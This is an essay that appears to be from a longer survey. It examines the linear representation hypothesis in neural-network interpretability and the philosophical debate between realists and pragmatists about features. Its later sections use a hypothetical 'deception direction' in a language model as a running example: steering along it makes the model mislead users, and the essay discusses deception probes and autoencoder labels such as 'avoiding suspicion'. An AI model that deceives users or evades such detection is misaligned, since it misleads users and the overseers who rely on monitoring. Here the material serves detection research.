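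For such networks the division into regions is a mathematical fact, so no experiment could refute it. The claim that the regions match meanings is testable, and the researchers made three predictions:

- *Nearby activations should share a meaning.* Most of the clusters they found did.
- *Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class.* They were, though the difference was small.
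- *As one scales an activation, the classifier's answer should change where there are many boundaries.* The boundaries were densest between the activation and the origin, but the answer often changed much further out, where there were few.

They also found directions in GPT-2 and the image classifier that mostly kept a single meaning across regions. The regions help explain why a direction can stop working at unusual strengths, as when researchers fix an entry at ten times its maximum. But regions are a poor replacement for directions, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and nobody has found a way to break them into parts that people can understand separately.

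### How far the hypothesis can stretch

Engels and colleagues responded to the circles by widening the hypothesis. They proposed that an activation is a sum of many sparse features, each of which may have several dimensions:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in activation space. Without further conditions, this description fits every network, since the whole activation could count as a single feature. The claim can be shown false only because it also requires features to have few dimensions, to be sparse and irreducible, and to occupy subspaces nearly at right angles to one another. However, the researchers had to treat irreducibility as a matter of degree. They also found few interpretable features with several dimensions, and didn't know why.

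One can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so a curve through the weekdays tells us little by itself. It describes the network only if the points between the days have intermediate meanings. The curve for numbers passed a test of this kind and the curve for weekdays failed one, so the wider hypothesis, which allows curved features, still rules something out.

A plain sum of animal features also can't distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck, an example from *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) suggest that networks multiply a vector for each item by a vector for its role, such as "subject" or "third digit", and then add up the products. When they used this formula to imitate the states of small recurrent networks, the networks' decoders still produced the right output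 99.97 per cent of the time. For sentences of one fixed form, the formula accounted for over 60 per cent of the variance in three large language models.

Zhang and McCoy also show that the formula predicts the success of linear probes, word analogies and sparse autoencoders, so that success isn't evidence for a plain sum of features over their proposal. But their proposal can also become empty. If the vectors for items and roles are long enough, the formula can assign any vector to any pair, and the proposal reduces to the claim that each pair has a vector.

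### "Not one of the some"

The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some features. Lee and colleagues argue that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question "wasn't one of the *some* features".

Taken literally, the weak form doesn't need this excuse, because one good example is enough to establish that something exists, and the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet supply several. But researchers use it as if it were a stronger claim. Someone who trains a linear probe for deception because "networks represent features linearly" is assuming that deception is one of the features represented this way, and evidence about bridges or board games doesn't show that it is. Lee and colleagues add that new models keep replacing old ones, so even evidence about the same feature may not apply to newer models.

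The Othello network shows how hard it can be to tell an excuse from a discovery. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any description of the board. Non-linear probes could read the colour of the pieces from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

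Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the network's layers, in per cent.

| Probe | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
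| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 33.9 | 37.0 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scored 61.8.

In the post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, Nanda took this as a sign of the hypothesis's "real predictive power". A sceptic could say that its defenders changed the feature until the hypothesis held. The prediction was only that some linear feature existed, and nobody had said how long researchers could search for one before rejecting the hypothesis.

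The new feature is more than an excuse because there is a reason to expect it and it led to further predictions that could have failed. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once. If the directions are right, adding them to the activations should change which moves the network predicts are legal. When Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a piece this way, the average number of errors, judged by the altered board, fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier non-linear editing method. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

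So the redefinition was a discovery about this network. It was a weaker test of the general hypothesis, because the hypothesis would not have been rejected if nobody had thought of "mine" and "yours". The board also doesn't explain everything the network does, since late in the game the network often settles on the legal moves before its board is complete. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version also had a linearly readable board but didn't use it to choose moves, while a four-layer version did use it.

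### A definition for one feature at a time

Lee and colleagues want to replace the slogan with claims about single features. To make such a claim, one first specifies:

- a model M and a location l in it, which together give each input x an activation emb(x)
- a distribution D of inputs
- a feature, given by its possible values and a function y that assigns one of them to each input
- a loss ℓ, which measures how far a reading is from the true value, and a tolerance ε

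The definition then separates two claims:

1. *Formation.* M represents the feature linearly at l if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which the average of ℓ(W emb(x) + b, y(x)) over D is at most ε.
2. *Use.* Given such a representation, one specifies an intervention on the activation. M uses the representation if the intervention changes the output in the way that the corresponding change in the feature would.

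This clears up the dispute about Othello. If we allow 5 per cent error in the fourth layer, "black or white" fails, with 25 per cent error, and "mine or yours" passes, with 1 per cent. The two claims are about different features, so the first still fails even though the second passes.

The definition allows W to be zero, in which case the probe ignores the network and always gives the same answer. For a feature that occurs in 1 per cent of texts, a probe that always answers "absent" has an error of 1 per cent and could pass. The tolerance therefore has to be lower than the error of such a probe. The first claim also concerns only whether a feature can be read out, so a feature that the network stores linearly can fail it. The three colours in two dimensions would fail if only small errors were allowed.

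More surprisingly, the weekdays are no longer a counterexample. The definition allows categories and lists of numbers as values, and a linear map can recover both the day and its place on the circle. The helix should also meet the definition if we take its cosines and sines as the values. Lee and colleagues list the weekdays and the helix as non-linear representations, but this is right only if a linear representation has to be a single direction. The size code of the small recurrent networks still does not meet the definition.

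### Whether anything general is left

If each claim concerns one feature in one model, "the linear representation hypothesis" becomes a template for thousands of separate hypotheses. Each can be shown false, but refuting one gives researchers little evidence about the others. This is a serious drawback, because researchers want a general hypothesis mainly to guide them in cases they haven't tested.

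Predicting when features will be linear is one way to recover generality. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on relations such as the one between a country and its capital. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a single linear map could turn the activation for the subject into the one for the object if the two often occurred together in the training data, but not if they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. This pattern predicts the outcome for untested relations, and a frequent pairing without a linear map would count against it. However, the claim that a relation is a linear map is weaker than the claim that it adds a fixed vector, and nobody has established that frequency causes the linearity.

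The recurrent networks suggest another condition, that a network uses separate subspaces when it has enough room for them. One could test this by varying a transformer's size and the number of features it must represent. Such predictions are bolder than the weak form and more plausible than the strong one.

Statistical tests are of limited help. Lee and colleagues describe studies that test whether a linear decoder beats chance, or whether activations fit human labels better than shuffled ones. Beating chance shows that some linear relation exists, but not that the network represents the feature linearly. In Othello, the linear probe for colour reached 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 62 per cent for guessing. With a thousand test games, this gap would easily pass a significance test, yet the probe misclassified about a quarter of the squares. A more useful null hypothesis would describe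 the activations of a network that represented its features in some other way, but it is hard to say what those activations would look like.

The best-known mathematical support has a narrower scope than its reputation suggests. Park and colleagues, whose work the survey also describes, studied pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product of its final activation h with that word's output vector u, so

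log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The difference between the two output vectors is therefore an exact probe for the model's preference between the words. Park and colleagues introduced the causal inner product, a different way of measuring lengths and angles, under which the same vector can be used to read a concept and to change it. But the equation holds only at the last layer, where the model multiplies the activation directly by the output vectors.

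In an appendix, Lee and colleagues argue that one can connect reading and changing at any layer, because adding αv to an activation raises the activation's inner product with v by α‖v‖². This holds for every vector, including a random one, so it can't show that v stands for anything. The theory also doesn't cover the middle layers, where linear probes and steering usually work best in experiments. Lee and colleagues suggest that non-linear representations turn up mostly in the last layer, but one of their three examples is the number helix, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found in the output of GPT-J's first layer.

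### Popper, Lakatos and moving the bar

A threshold protects against wishful thinking only if researchers choose it before they see the results and check that some possible result would miss it. McCann set thresholds in advance for four tests of how well a description matched a two-layer network, so that nobody could quietly weaken a claim after it failed. Three of the tests could not fail when the description came from the same network, because one compared the network's weights with themselves and the other two compared measurements with a formula mathematically equal to them. The fourth test could fail, and the description missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. Comparisons between separately trained networks could also fail, and their failure led McCann to look for a rotation between the networks.

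Lee and colleagues take the demand for falsifiability from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper knew that scientists can save a theory from any result by adding assumptions, and accepted such additions only if they didn't make the theory harder to test. Imre Lakatos thought we should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories with a common core. Scientists protect the core by adjusting the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

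Astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed an unseen planet existed. They found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they assumed another planet and named it Vulcan, but it doesn't exist.

The linear hypothesis is more like what Lakatos called a research programme than a single claim. Its core is the idea that neural networks represent features mainly as directions. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its revisions led to successful new predictions. The switch to "mine" and "yours" resembles the discovery of Neptune in this respect, because it led to interventions that worked. The move from directions to curved shapes worked for numbers but did less well for weekdays. Someone who replies that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features said to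 be linear makes no new prediction. By Lakatos's standard the programme has done fairly well so far, but he set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating one. Someone who wants to rely on a deception probe next month still needs a claim about that probe, with a stated margin of error, that could turn out false.

Neither standard tests realism directly, because linear readability doesn't identify a unique direction. A realist who names a specific direction can be proved wrong about where the network writes it or which parts read it. But if the realist claims only that *some* directions are definite parts of the network, that claim is as hard to refute as the weak hypothesis.

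### What would count against pragmatism

Pragmatism is a standard for judging descriptions, so no experiment can refute it as a counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis. But a linear description can fail by the pragmatist's own standard. In the recurrent network with 64 units, editing through a subspace for each position never worked, while editing by size worked in 87 per cent of cases, so the linear description was useless for editing that network. In Othello, linear edits did slightly better than non-linear ones and were much simpler. For numbers, the better description depends on the task, since the helix did better than the nine main axes at addition and worse at multiplying by 1.5.

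A pragmatist can also change the standard after a direction fails a test. If the direction fails to steer a model, the pragmatist can say it is still useful for monitoring, and if it fails at that, for exploring. To rule this out, the pragmatist has to name, before running the test, the purpose, the inputs, the rival method and the margin by which the direction must beat it.

Pragmatism would face a deeper problem if we couldn't predict from a description's record how it would do on new tasks. Suppose two descriptions of the animal-drawing network, one by species and one by the fifty attributes, had done equally well on every test so far. Suppose also that researchers could regularly predict which of two such descriptions would succeed next by checking which variables the network itself writes and reads. Judging descriptions only by their past success would then leave out something important.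 A pragmatist could add this check to the useful tests, but would then be following the realist's advice.

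## Pragmatism and the positions between it and realism

Pragmatists and realists move closer together when pragmatists check which variables a network writes and reads, or when realists give up on a complete catalogue of features. Philosophers have worked out several positions between the two, mostly in debates about atoms, light and minds.

A hypothetical case makes these positions easier to compare. Researchers record a language model's activations while it gives honest and deceptive answers, and find a direction along which the activations for the two kinds of answer differ. A linear probe along this direction detects deceptive answers in new texts with 95 per cent accuracy. Adding the direction to the activations makes the model mislead its users more often, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The researchers announce that they have found the model's "deception feature".

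Joshi and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging an explanation. It is *ontologically faithful* if it describes the structure that is really there, and *instrumentally adequate* if it serves its purpose, such as prediction or control. They think that much interpretability research implies faithfulness but demonstrates only adequacy. As their main example, they say that a probe can read parts of speech from BERT, but that removing this information had little effect on the model. This misdescribes the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, in which removing parts of speech considerably harmed the model's performance. Phrase boundaries would have been a better example.

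The label "deception" raises a separate problem. Williams and colleagues explain that, on the standard philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false. A model that writes a villain's lines or gets a date wrong produces falsehoods without deceiving anyone. So the researchers' announcement could be wrong because the network doesn't single out this direction, or because the direction represents something other than deception.

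### James's squirrel and Dewey's tools

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes a camping party that argued about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The squirrel was on a tree trunk, and as the man walked round the tree, it moved too, always keeping the trunk between them. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means in practice. The man was north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but he was never behind it. Once everyone agrees on that, nothing is left to argue about. James wanted to treat philosophical disputes the same way, by asking what practical difference it would make if one side were right. In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), John Dewey compared ideas to tools, whose value lies in how well they work.

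To a pragmatist, the claim that researchers have found a "deception direction" in a model means that people can use this direction to detect deceptive answers and make them rarer, in certain kinds of text. If a second direction did both equally well, it would make no practical difference which one was called the real one. William James made a similar point about a dispute over whether a man circling a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk.

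A pragmatist need not accept every label that works once. James meant useful in the long run and on the whole, and practical differences can call for finer distinctions than the researchers drew. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms in a model that all conceal information. One hides from regulators the model's ability to write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. If the deception direction were active in all three, subtracting it might remove two protections along with the danger. A pragmatist would then have reason to look for a better description, even if the probe were accurate.

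Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other situations, which depends on having identified the right structure. They mention cases where probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the texts changed. The objection shows that past success alone is too weak a standard. But pragmatists can accept this without becoming realists, because they can also check whether success carries over by testing on more varied texts. A theorem guaranteeing that success carries over would also rest on assumptions that need testing.

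### Van Fraassen without hidden entities

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims for empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody ever observes. On this view, accepting a theory of electrons requires believing that it is empirically adequate and being willing to work with it, but doesn't require believing in electrons. Joshi and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders and say that we can use a dictionary's features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

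The position fits networks less well than this suggests, because a network contains nothing as hidden as an electron. Van Fraassen counted as observable only what people can perceive without instruments. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but a particle in a cloud chamber doesn't, because we see only its track. The electric charges in a computer chip are also unobservable by this standard, but claims about activations are claims about numbers, which anyone with the weights and enough patience could work out with pencil and paper. The deception direction, like every other direction in the space, is a list of numbers, so nobody needs to be agnostic about whether it exists. The dispute is about whether a description that uses it is privileged.

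Van Fraassen was also sceptical of objective facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. This scepticism has less force here too, since researchers can run the same network again on the same text with one activation changed and see what would have happened in the first run if that activation had been different.

Van Fraassen's account of how to choose between theories holds up best. It treats simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to use a theory, but not to believe it. On this view, an analyst who prefers the sparser of two equally accurate dictionaries has chosen the more convenient description, and shouldn't conclude that the network works that way. Van Fraassen also held that an explanation answers a question whose meaning depends on context. Someone who asks why a model told a customer that a product was in stock may want to know why it didn't say "sold out", or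 why it answered at all. The deception direction might help answer the first question but be irrelevant to the second.

Convenience and truth can be hard to separate, though. The dictionary of six colours and shapes and the dictionary of nine combinations do equally well on the training data but differ on an unseen blue square. An empirically adequate dictionary must also be right about inputs that nobody has tried, so the choice between these two isn't merely a matter of convenience. A constructive empiricist about networks can believe everything a good dictionary implies about activations and outputs, for every text and every intervention, while withholding only the belief that its directions are the network's own. It is hard to say what that belief would add.

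### What all good descriptions share

Structural realism is a view about what we know when equally successful theories disagree about the nature of things. Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the relations a theory describes can outlast its account of the things related. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 with an example from optics. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic medium, the ether. The ether doesn't exist, but James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism gives the same equations. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

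Joshi and colleagues give a structural reading of identifiability, the question of whether the evidence fixes one answer. On their reading, we know only what stays the same across all the equally good descriptions. The differences between those descriptions are like the choice between two coordinate systems for the same map. Researchers often talk instead as if the aim were to recover the true hidden variables and any remaining ambiguity were a nuisance.

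Suppose that every text in a sample is about either finance or medicine and is either honest or deceptive. The model adds one vector for the topic and another for honesty. The following two descriptions then give exactly the same activations:

| Vector for | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| Deceptive | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Finance | (0, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Medicine | (5, 0) | (8, −1) |

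A deceptive text about finance, for example, has the activation (3, 1) + (0, 4) = (3, 5) in A and (0, 2) + (3, 3) = (3, 5) in B. The two vectors for "deceptive", (3, 1) and (0, 2), are 72 degrees apart. But the step from honest to deceptive is (2, 1) in both descriptions, so adding (2, 1) to an honest text's activation gives the activation of a deceptive text. A structural realist would say that the researchers have found this step but not a vector that stands for deception by itself. They couldn't work out from this sample which vector that was.

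Other evidence might distinguish description A from description B. Joshi and colleagues use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for what something allows a particular agent to do. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. In the example, a finance text that was neither honest nor deceptive could distinguish the two descriptions. If the model added nothing for honesty in such a text, description A would predict the activation (0, 4) and description B would predict (3, 3). What counts as structure therefore depends on which texts and interventions are available.

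How much has to stay the same also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a description fixed up to stretching, rotating and shifting the space, since a flat boundary can still separate two groups after any of these changes. Steering may need the right subspace for a concept, and editing a single fact needs the individual elements. So the deception direction could be determined well enough for a detector but not for an edit.

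The mathematician Max Newman raised the main difficulty for structuralism in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell. Saying only that some relations with a certain structure hold among a set of things tells us almost nothing, because such relations exist whenever there are enough things. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for networks, showing that almost any network matches any algorithm for its task if any reversible map is allowed. A structural realist about networks therefore has to say which relations count. The natural choice is the relations that the network's own operations produce, such as the effect of one activation on another through the weights, but a structural realist who makes this choice accepts much of ordinary realism.

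Worrall thought that beyond its structure, light has a nature we may never know. James Ladyman has defended a more radical version of structural realism, on which structure is all there is. The radical version suits networks better because an activation, unlike light on Worrall's view, has no hidden nature behind its value and its effects.

### Dennett's test for a pattern

Daniel Dennett proposed a different middle position in "Real Patterns" (1991). He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of them, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

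His examples include pictures of black and white bars in which some dots have the wrong colour. Listing 900 dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the exceptions take about 90. The bars are a real pattern even though the picture doesn't fit them perfectly. If half the dots were wrong, at random, the rule would save nothing.

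The same test works for a feature dictionary. If an activation has 1,000 coordinates and we record each with 8 bits, listing the activation takes 8,000 bits. A dictionary with 16,384 entries, of which 32 are active at a time, needs 14 bits to name each active entry and perhaps 8 for its value, or 32 × 22 = 704 bits in total. But the dictionary doesn't reconstruct the activation exactly, so a fair comparison must also count the bits needed to record the errors. If the activations and the errors are both spread evenly over the coordinates and follow a bell curve, and the dictionary explains a share R of the variance, then recording the errors takes ½ log₂(1/(1 − R)) fewer bits per coordinate than recording the activation to the same precision.

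The table applies this formula to the shares of variance that Korznikov and colleagues reported for three of their dictionaries. It uses the invented sizes above, so the results are only illustrative.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Bits saved | Bits for the active entries | Net saving per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 1,368 | 704 | 664 |
| Soft-frozen | 79% | 1,126 | 704 | 422 |
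| Fixed random directions | 57% | 609 | 704 | −95 |

The trained dictionary passes, but it shortens the description by only about 8 per cent. We also have to list the dictionary once, which takes 16,384 × 8,000 bits, or about 131 million. The net savings offset these bits after about 197,000 activations, a small number for a language model. The dictionary with fixed random directions fails, despite its good probing score.

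The test can also correct a mistake that sparsity encourages. If all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common, naming one combination takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Naming the colour and shape separately takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3, which is also 3.17 bits, but the dictionary then needs only six directions instead of nine, so the total description is shorter. The network uses these six directions, whereas the sparsity penalty favoured the nine combinations.

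This agreement depends on the data. If the only inputs were red circles, green triangles and blue squares, a dictionary of three directions would give the shortest description, even though the network still had six. A rare feature might also fail the test in a small sample and pass it in a larger one. Listing the deception direction takes 8,000 bits, so if it saved 10 bits each time it was active, it would shorten the description only if it was active more than 800 times. Dennett's criterion applies to a pattern in particular data, whereas a realist would want to say that the direction was there all along.

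Dennett also accepted that the same data can contain two different patterns that are equally real, even if people who use them disagree about what is pattern and what is noise. This form of realism doesn't require a single correct set of patterns, so the deception direction and a rival direction could both be as real as a chess player's desire to win.

### The exchange over language models

In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take up the idea of real patterns in a debate about linguistics. They argue that grammatical structure is a real pattern even if neither brains nor networks have grammar built in. One could in principle explain why "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is" by tracing every neuron or every weight, but an account without the concept of a grammatical subject would be hopelessly complex. They compare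 such an account to Dennett's story of aliens who predict people's movements atom by atom, and who can tell that a person will move towards the coffee shop without knowing that the person wants coffee.

The journal published Futrell and Mahowald's article with commentaries. In one, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns are supposed to be in people's linguistic output or in their minds. They also discuss Dennett's other well-known example, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules and complicated moving shapes emerge. They point out that this seems to be the reverse of Futrell and Mahowald's picture, which treats tidy grammar as the higher level and the messy network as its basis.

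Nefdt and Ladyman stress that a real pattern depends on *modal structure*, the facts about what would happen under different conditions. A model can capture this structure partially, and several models can capture different aspects of it. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they apply the same standard to language models, which they consider good scientific models of some aspects of language insofar as the models capture its modal structure.

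In a commentary, Raphaël Millière objects that the notion of a "real pattern" is too broad, since many stable statistical regularities would qualify. Millière argues that linguistic theories have traditionally been hypotheses about algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for building and transforming representations. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements such an algorithm, by matching the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. To keep these matches from being trivial, Millière would allow only simple ones and require the algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and on unfamiliar inputs.

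In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald say that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to that belief. Yet we successfully predict people's behaviour by attributing beliefs to them. A pattern can be real, then, without matching any single mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the kind of test Millière describes, but doubt that it will cleanly show which algorithms are the real ones. They suggest that researchers may have to get more comfortable with "shades of gray".

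This reply supports realism about directions less than the phrase "real pattern" suggests. If Futrell and Mahowald are right, deception could be a real pattern in a model's behavior even if the model has no deception direction. To establish that the pattern is a direction, a realist would need to meet something more like Millière's standard, for example by showing that swapping the direction's value between two runs changes the answer as a change of intention would. Nefdt and Ladyman's question also applies, since a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers might belong to a pattern in the model's own decisions or only to a pattern in the texts about liars that the model learned from.

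### What makes a direction stand for deception

Being privileged isn't enough to make a direction a representation of deception. Beckmann and Queloz present the sceptic's worry that any efficient text predictor will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world, and that correlation alone doesn't make a variable represent anything. They report two stricter conditions from recent work: the variable must help cause the relevant behaviour, and the system must exploit it in a way that explains its success at a task. They think steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows this, but steering doesn't show whether the model exploits the direction when researchers don't intervene.

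Philosophers of cognitive science disagree about how much more there is to representation. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a fairly realist account. A state represents something if it has a useful relation to it, such as a reliable correlation, and this relation helps explain how the system performs tasks that a process such as learning or natural selection has stabilised. On this account, whether the direction represents deception is a matter of fact, but the answer may surprise the researchers. A model trained to predict text does better if it tracks when a character is lying, so the direction's content might be "someone in this text is deceiving someone" rather than "I am deceiving the user".

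Rosa Cao also stresses use in "Putting Representations to Use" (2022). On this approach, a probe's accuracy matters less than what later layers do with the direction. If those layers use the direction only to choose a villain's next words, it isn't a sign that the model is about to mislead anyone.

Frances Egan's account is the most deflationary. She holds that the scientific theory proper specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes. Describing what its states represent in everyday terms is a *gloss*, which connects the computation to the ability we want to explain. For the invented case, the theory proper would describe how the network computes the projection and what later layers do with it. Calling the result "deception" would help people see why it matters, but someone with different interests could gloss the same computation differently without being wrong about the network.

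Dimitri Coelho Mollo defends deflationary realism, a view between realism and pragmatism. It treats internal representations as part of an idealised model that draws on how people use public representations, such as maps and sentences. The model describes something real in the system, but only approximately, much as a frictionless plane approximates a real slope. A deception direction could then be a real part of the network even though "deception" describes its role only roughly.

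The accounts differ when the direction is active on a novel in which a detective bluffs a suspect with true but misleading remarks. This activation is an error if training gave the direction the function of tracking false statements, but correct if its function is to track attempts to mislead. Beckmann and Queloz cite Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training, as a form of selection, can give a network's internal states functions of this kind, which makes error possible. On Egan's view, whether the activation counts as an error depends on the gloss. Researchers who want to report a false-alarm rate have to choose a definition of deception on any of these accounts, but only on the more realist ones can they be wrong about what the network itself tracks.

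### Would success be a coincidence?

Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. The corresponding argument for the deception direction has three premises:

1. Changing activations along the direction alters how often the model deceives, in the way the label predicts and on kinds of text the researchers didn't use to find it.
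2. If the direction were a definite part of how the network works, this is what we should expect.
3. If it were not, such success would be a very unlikely coincidence.
4. So the success is strong evidence that the direction is a definite part of how the network works.

Van Fraassen replied to Putnam that the success of current theories is no more surprising than the fitness of living species, because unsuccessful theories are discarded just as unfit species die out. Interpretability researchers also keep only the candidates that pass their tests. If they search 34 million dictionary entries, and one in 10,000 would pass a given test by luck, they should expect 3,400 lucky entries. If they then run a second, independent test that is just as strict, they should expect only 0.34 to pass both. Selection therefore can't explain repeated success on fresh tests unless the tests share a flaw, for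 example if every "deceptive" text in all of them is also impolite.

The better reply denies the third premise. A direction can work reliably without being the one the network uses, as long as the two overlap. Suppose the network reads deception along d, and the researchers steer with a direction 60 degrees away from d. Adding 4 units of theirs raises the projection onto d by 4 × cos 60° = 2, as adding 2 units of d would. Their success is then no coincidence, even though they have named the wrong direction. Braun's steering vectors are distinct but about equally effective, which makes this more than a theoretical possibility. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can also work through a normally dormant route.

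So the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that something in the network accounts for the success and the direction is related to it. This is still useful, and it is more than a strict pragmatist needs to claim. To show that the direction itself accounts for the success, a realist has to find out where the network writes the information and which later parts read it.

### Rival descriptions that fit equally well

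The main argument for pragmatism starts from the fact that the direction has rivals. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and associate it especially with W. V. O. Quine:

1. Several different decompositions of the network reconstruct its activations, predict its outputs and guide interventions equally well.
2. No other evidence favours one of them.
3. So the evidence doesn't support the claim that one of them is the network's own decomposition.
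4. So we should choose between them by how useful they are for a given purpose.

Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of biology. They reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, and think this assumption makes feature splitting look like a defect. A biologist can explain a nerve cell's firing as one step in how the brain works, or as the result of channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Neither is the one true account, and which matters more depends on the question being asked.

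The comparison works for descriptions at different levels because these fit together, as the channels explain the firing. It works less well for descriptions that compete at the same level. The dictionaries of six and nine directions compete in this way, since they give different predictions for an untried combination. Pluralists who recommend using several decompositions need to say whether they mean decompositions at different levels or competing ones at the same level.

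A realist can also attack the second premise, which may be true now but false after the next experiment. The six and the nine tie only until someone tries a blue square, and descriptions A and B tie only until someone finds a text that is neither honest nor deceptive. Many of the rivals in the literature tie only on the measures that researchers happened to use, and data on what each layer writes and reads could separate them. The realist can add that rivals often share a good deal, such as the step of (2, 1), and that the argument gives no reason to doubt what they share.

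The remaining cases are ties between two descriptions that no text or intervention could break. In physics, a realist can say that one of two theories that make all the same predictions is still true, because they differ about something hidden, even if we cannot know which. This is much harder to say about a neural network, because once the weights, every activation and the result of every possible intervention are given, the two descriptions have nothing left in the network to differ about. A realist could appeal to the network's training history, but if both descriptions also fit that history, they differ only in wording.

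## What each position asks of interpretability research

Realists and pragmatists can agree on every result so far and still want to run different experiments next. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model will deceive people. Its interpretability team trains a sparse autoencoder with a million entries on one layer, has another model label the entries, and searches the labels for anything related to deception, but finds nothing. What the team can conclude and should do next depends on whether it takes the realist or the pragmatist position.

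### A missing entry as evidence

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network works entirely with directions that each have one meaning. A realist who accepts it would think the team is doing the right kind of work. On this view, research should aim for a complete catalogue of features, and a missing entry is evidence that the model lacks the feature. The realist would also want different methods to agree, since they are all meant to find the same directions, and would want the team to repeat the search with other random seeds, dictionary sizes and layers before reporting anything.

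Failing to find a feature is stronger evidence that it is absent if the search usually finds features that exist. Suppose the team initially thought the model was as likely to have the feature as to lack it. If the search finds nine in ten of the features that exist, an empty result lowers the probability that the model has the feature from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the search finds only three in ten, the probability falls to 41 per cent.

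Repeating the search with more autoencoders helps less than one might expect, because they are all built on the assumption that features are sparse directions, so their failures aren't independent. Three independent searches that each miss a feature 30 per cent of the time would all miss it in only about 3 per cent of cases. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the model represents deception in some way other than as a sparse direction, three autoencoders could easily all miss it at least that often.

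In this case, the team also shouldn't have started from even odds, since a model trained to predict text does so better if it tracks who is lying. If the team was 99 per cent sure beforehand that the model represented deception somehow, even an empty result from the search that finds nine in ten features leaves it 91 per cent sure. The search most likely missed something. Similar searches have found relevant entries in other models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the labels of an autoencoder for the company's model Claude Mythos Preview.

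A more modest realist, who claims only that some directions are definite parts of the network, can't conclude from the missing dictionary entry that the feature is absent. A structural realist would look for the step from honest to deceptive answers, which several equally good dictionaries might share even if none had an entry for it.

A pragmatist would conclude that this dictionary, labelled in this way, doesn't help find deception, and would next try something simpler, such as reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe on honest and deceptive answers. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained them on answers the model gave when told to be honest or deceptive, and on answers from simple role-playing scenarios.

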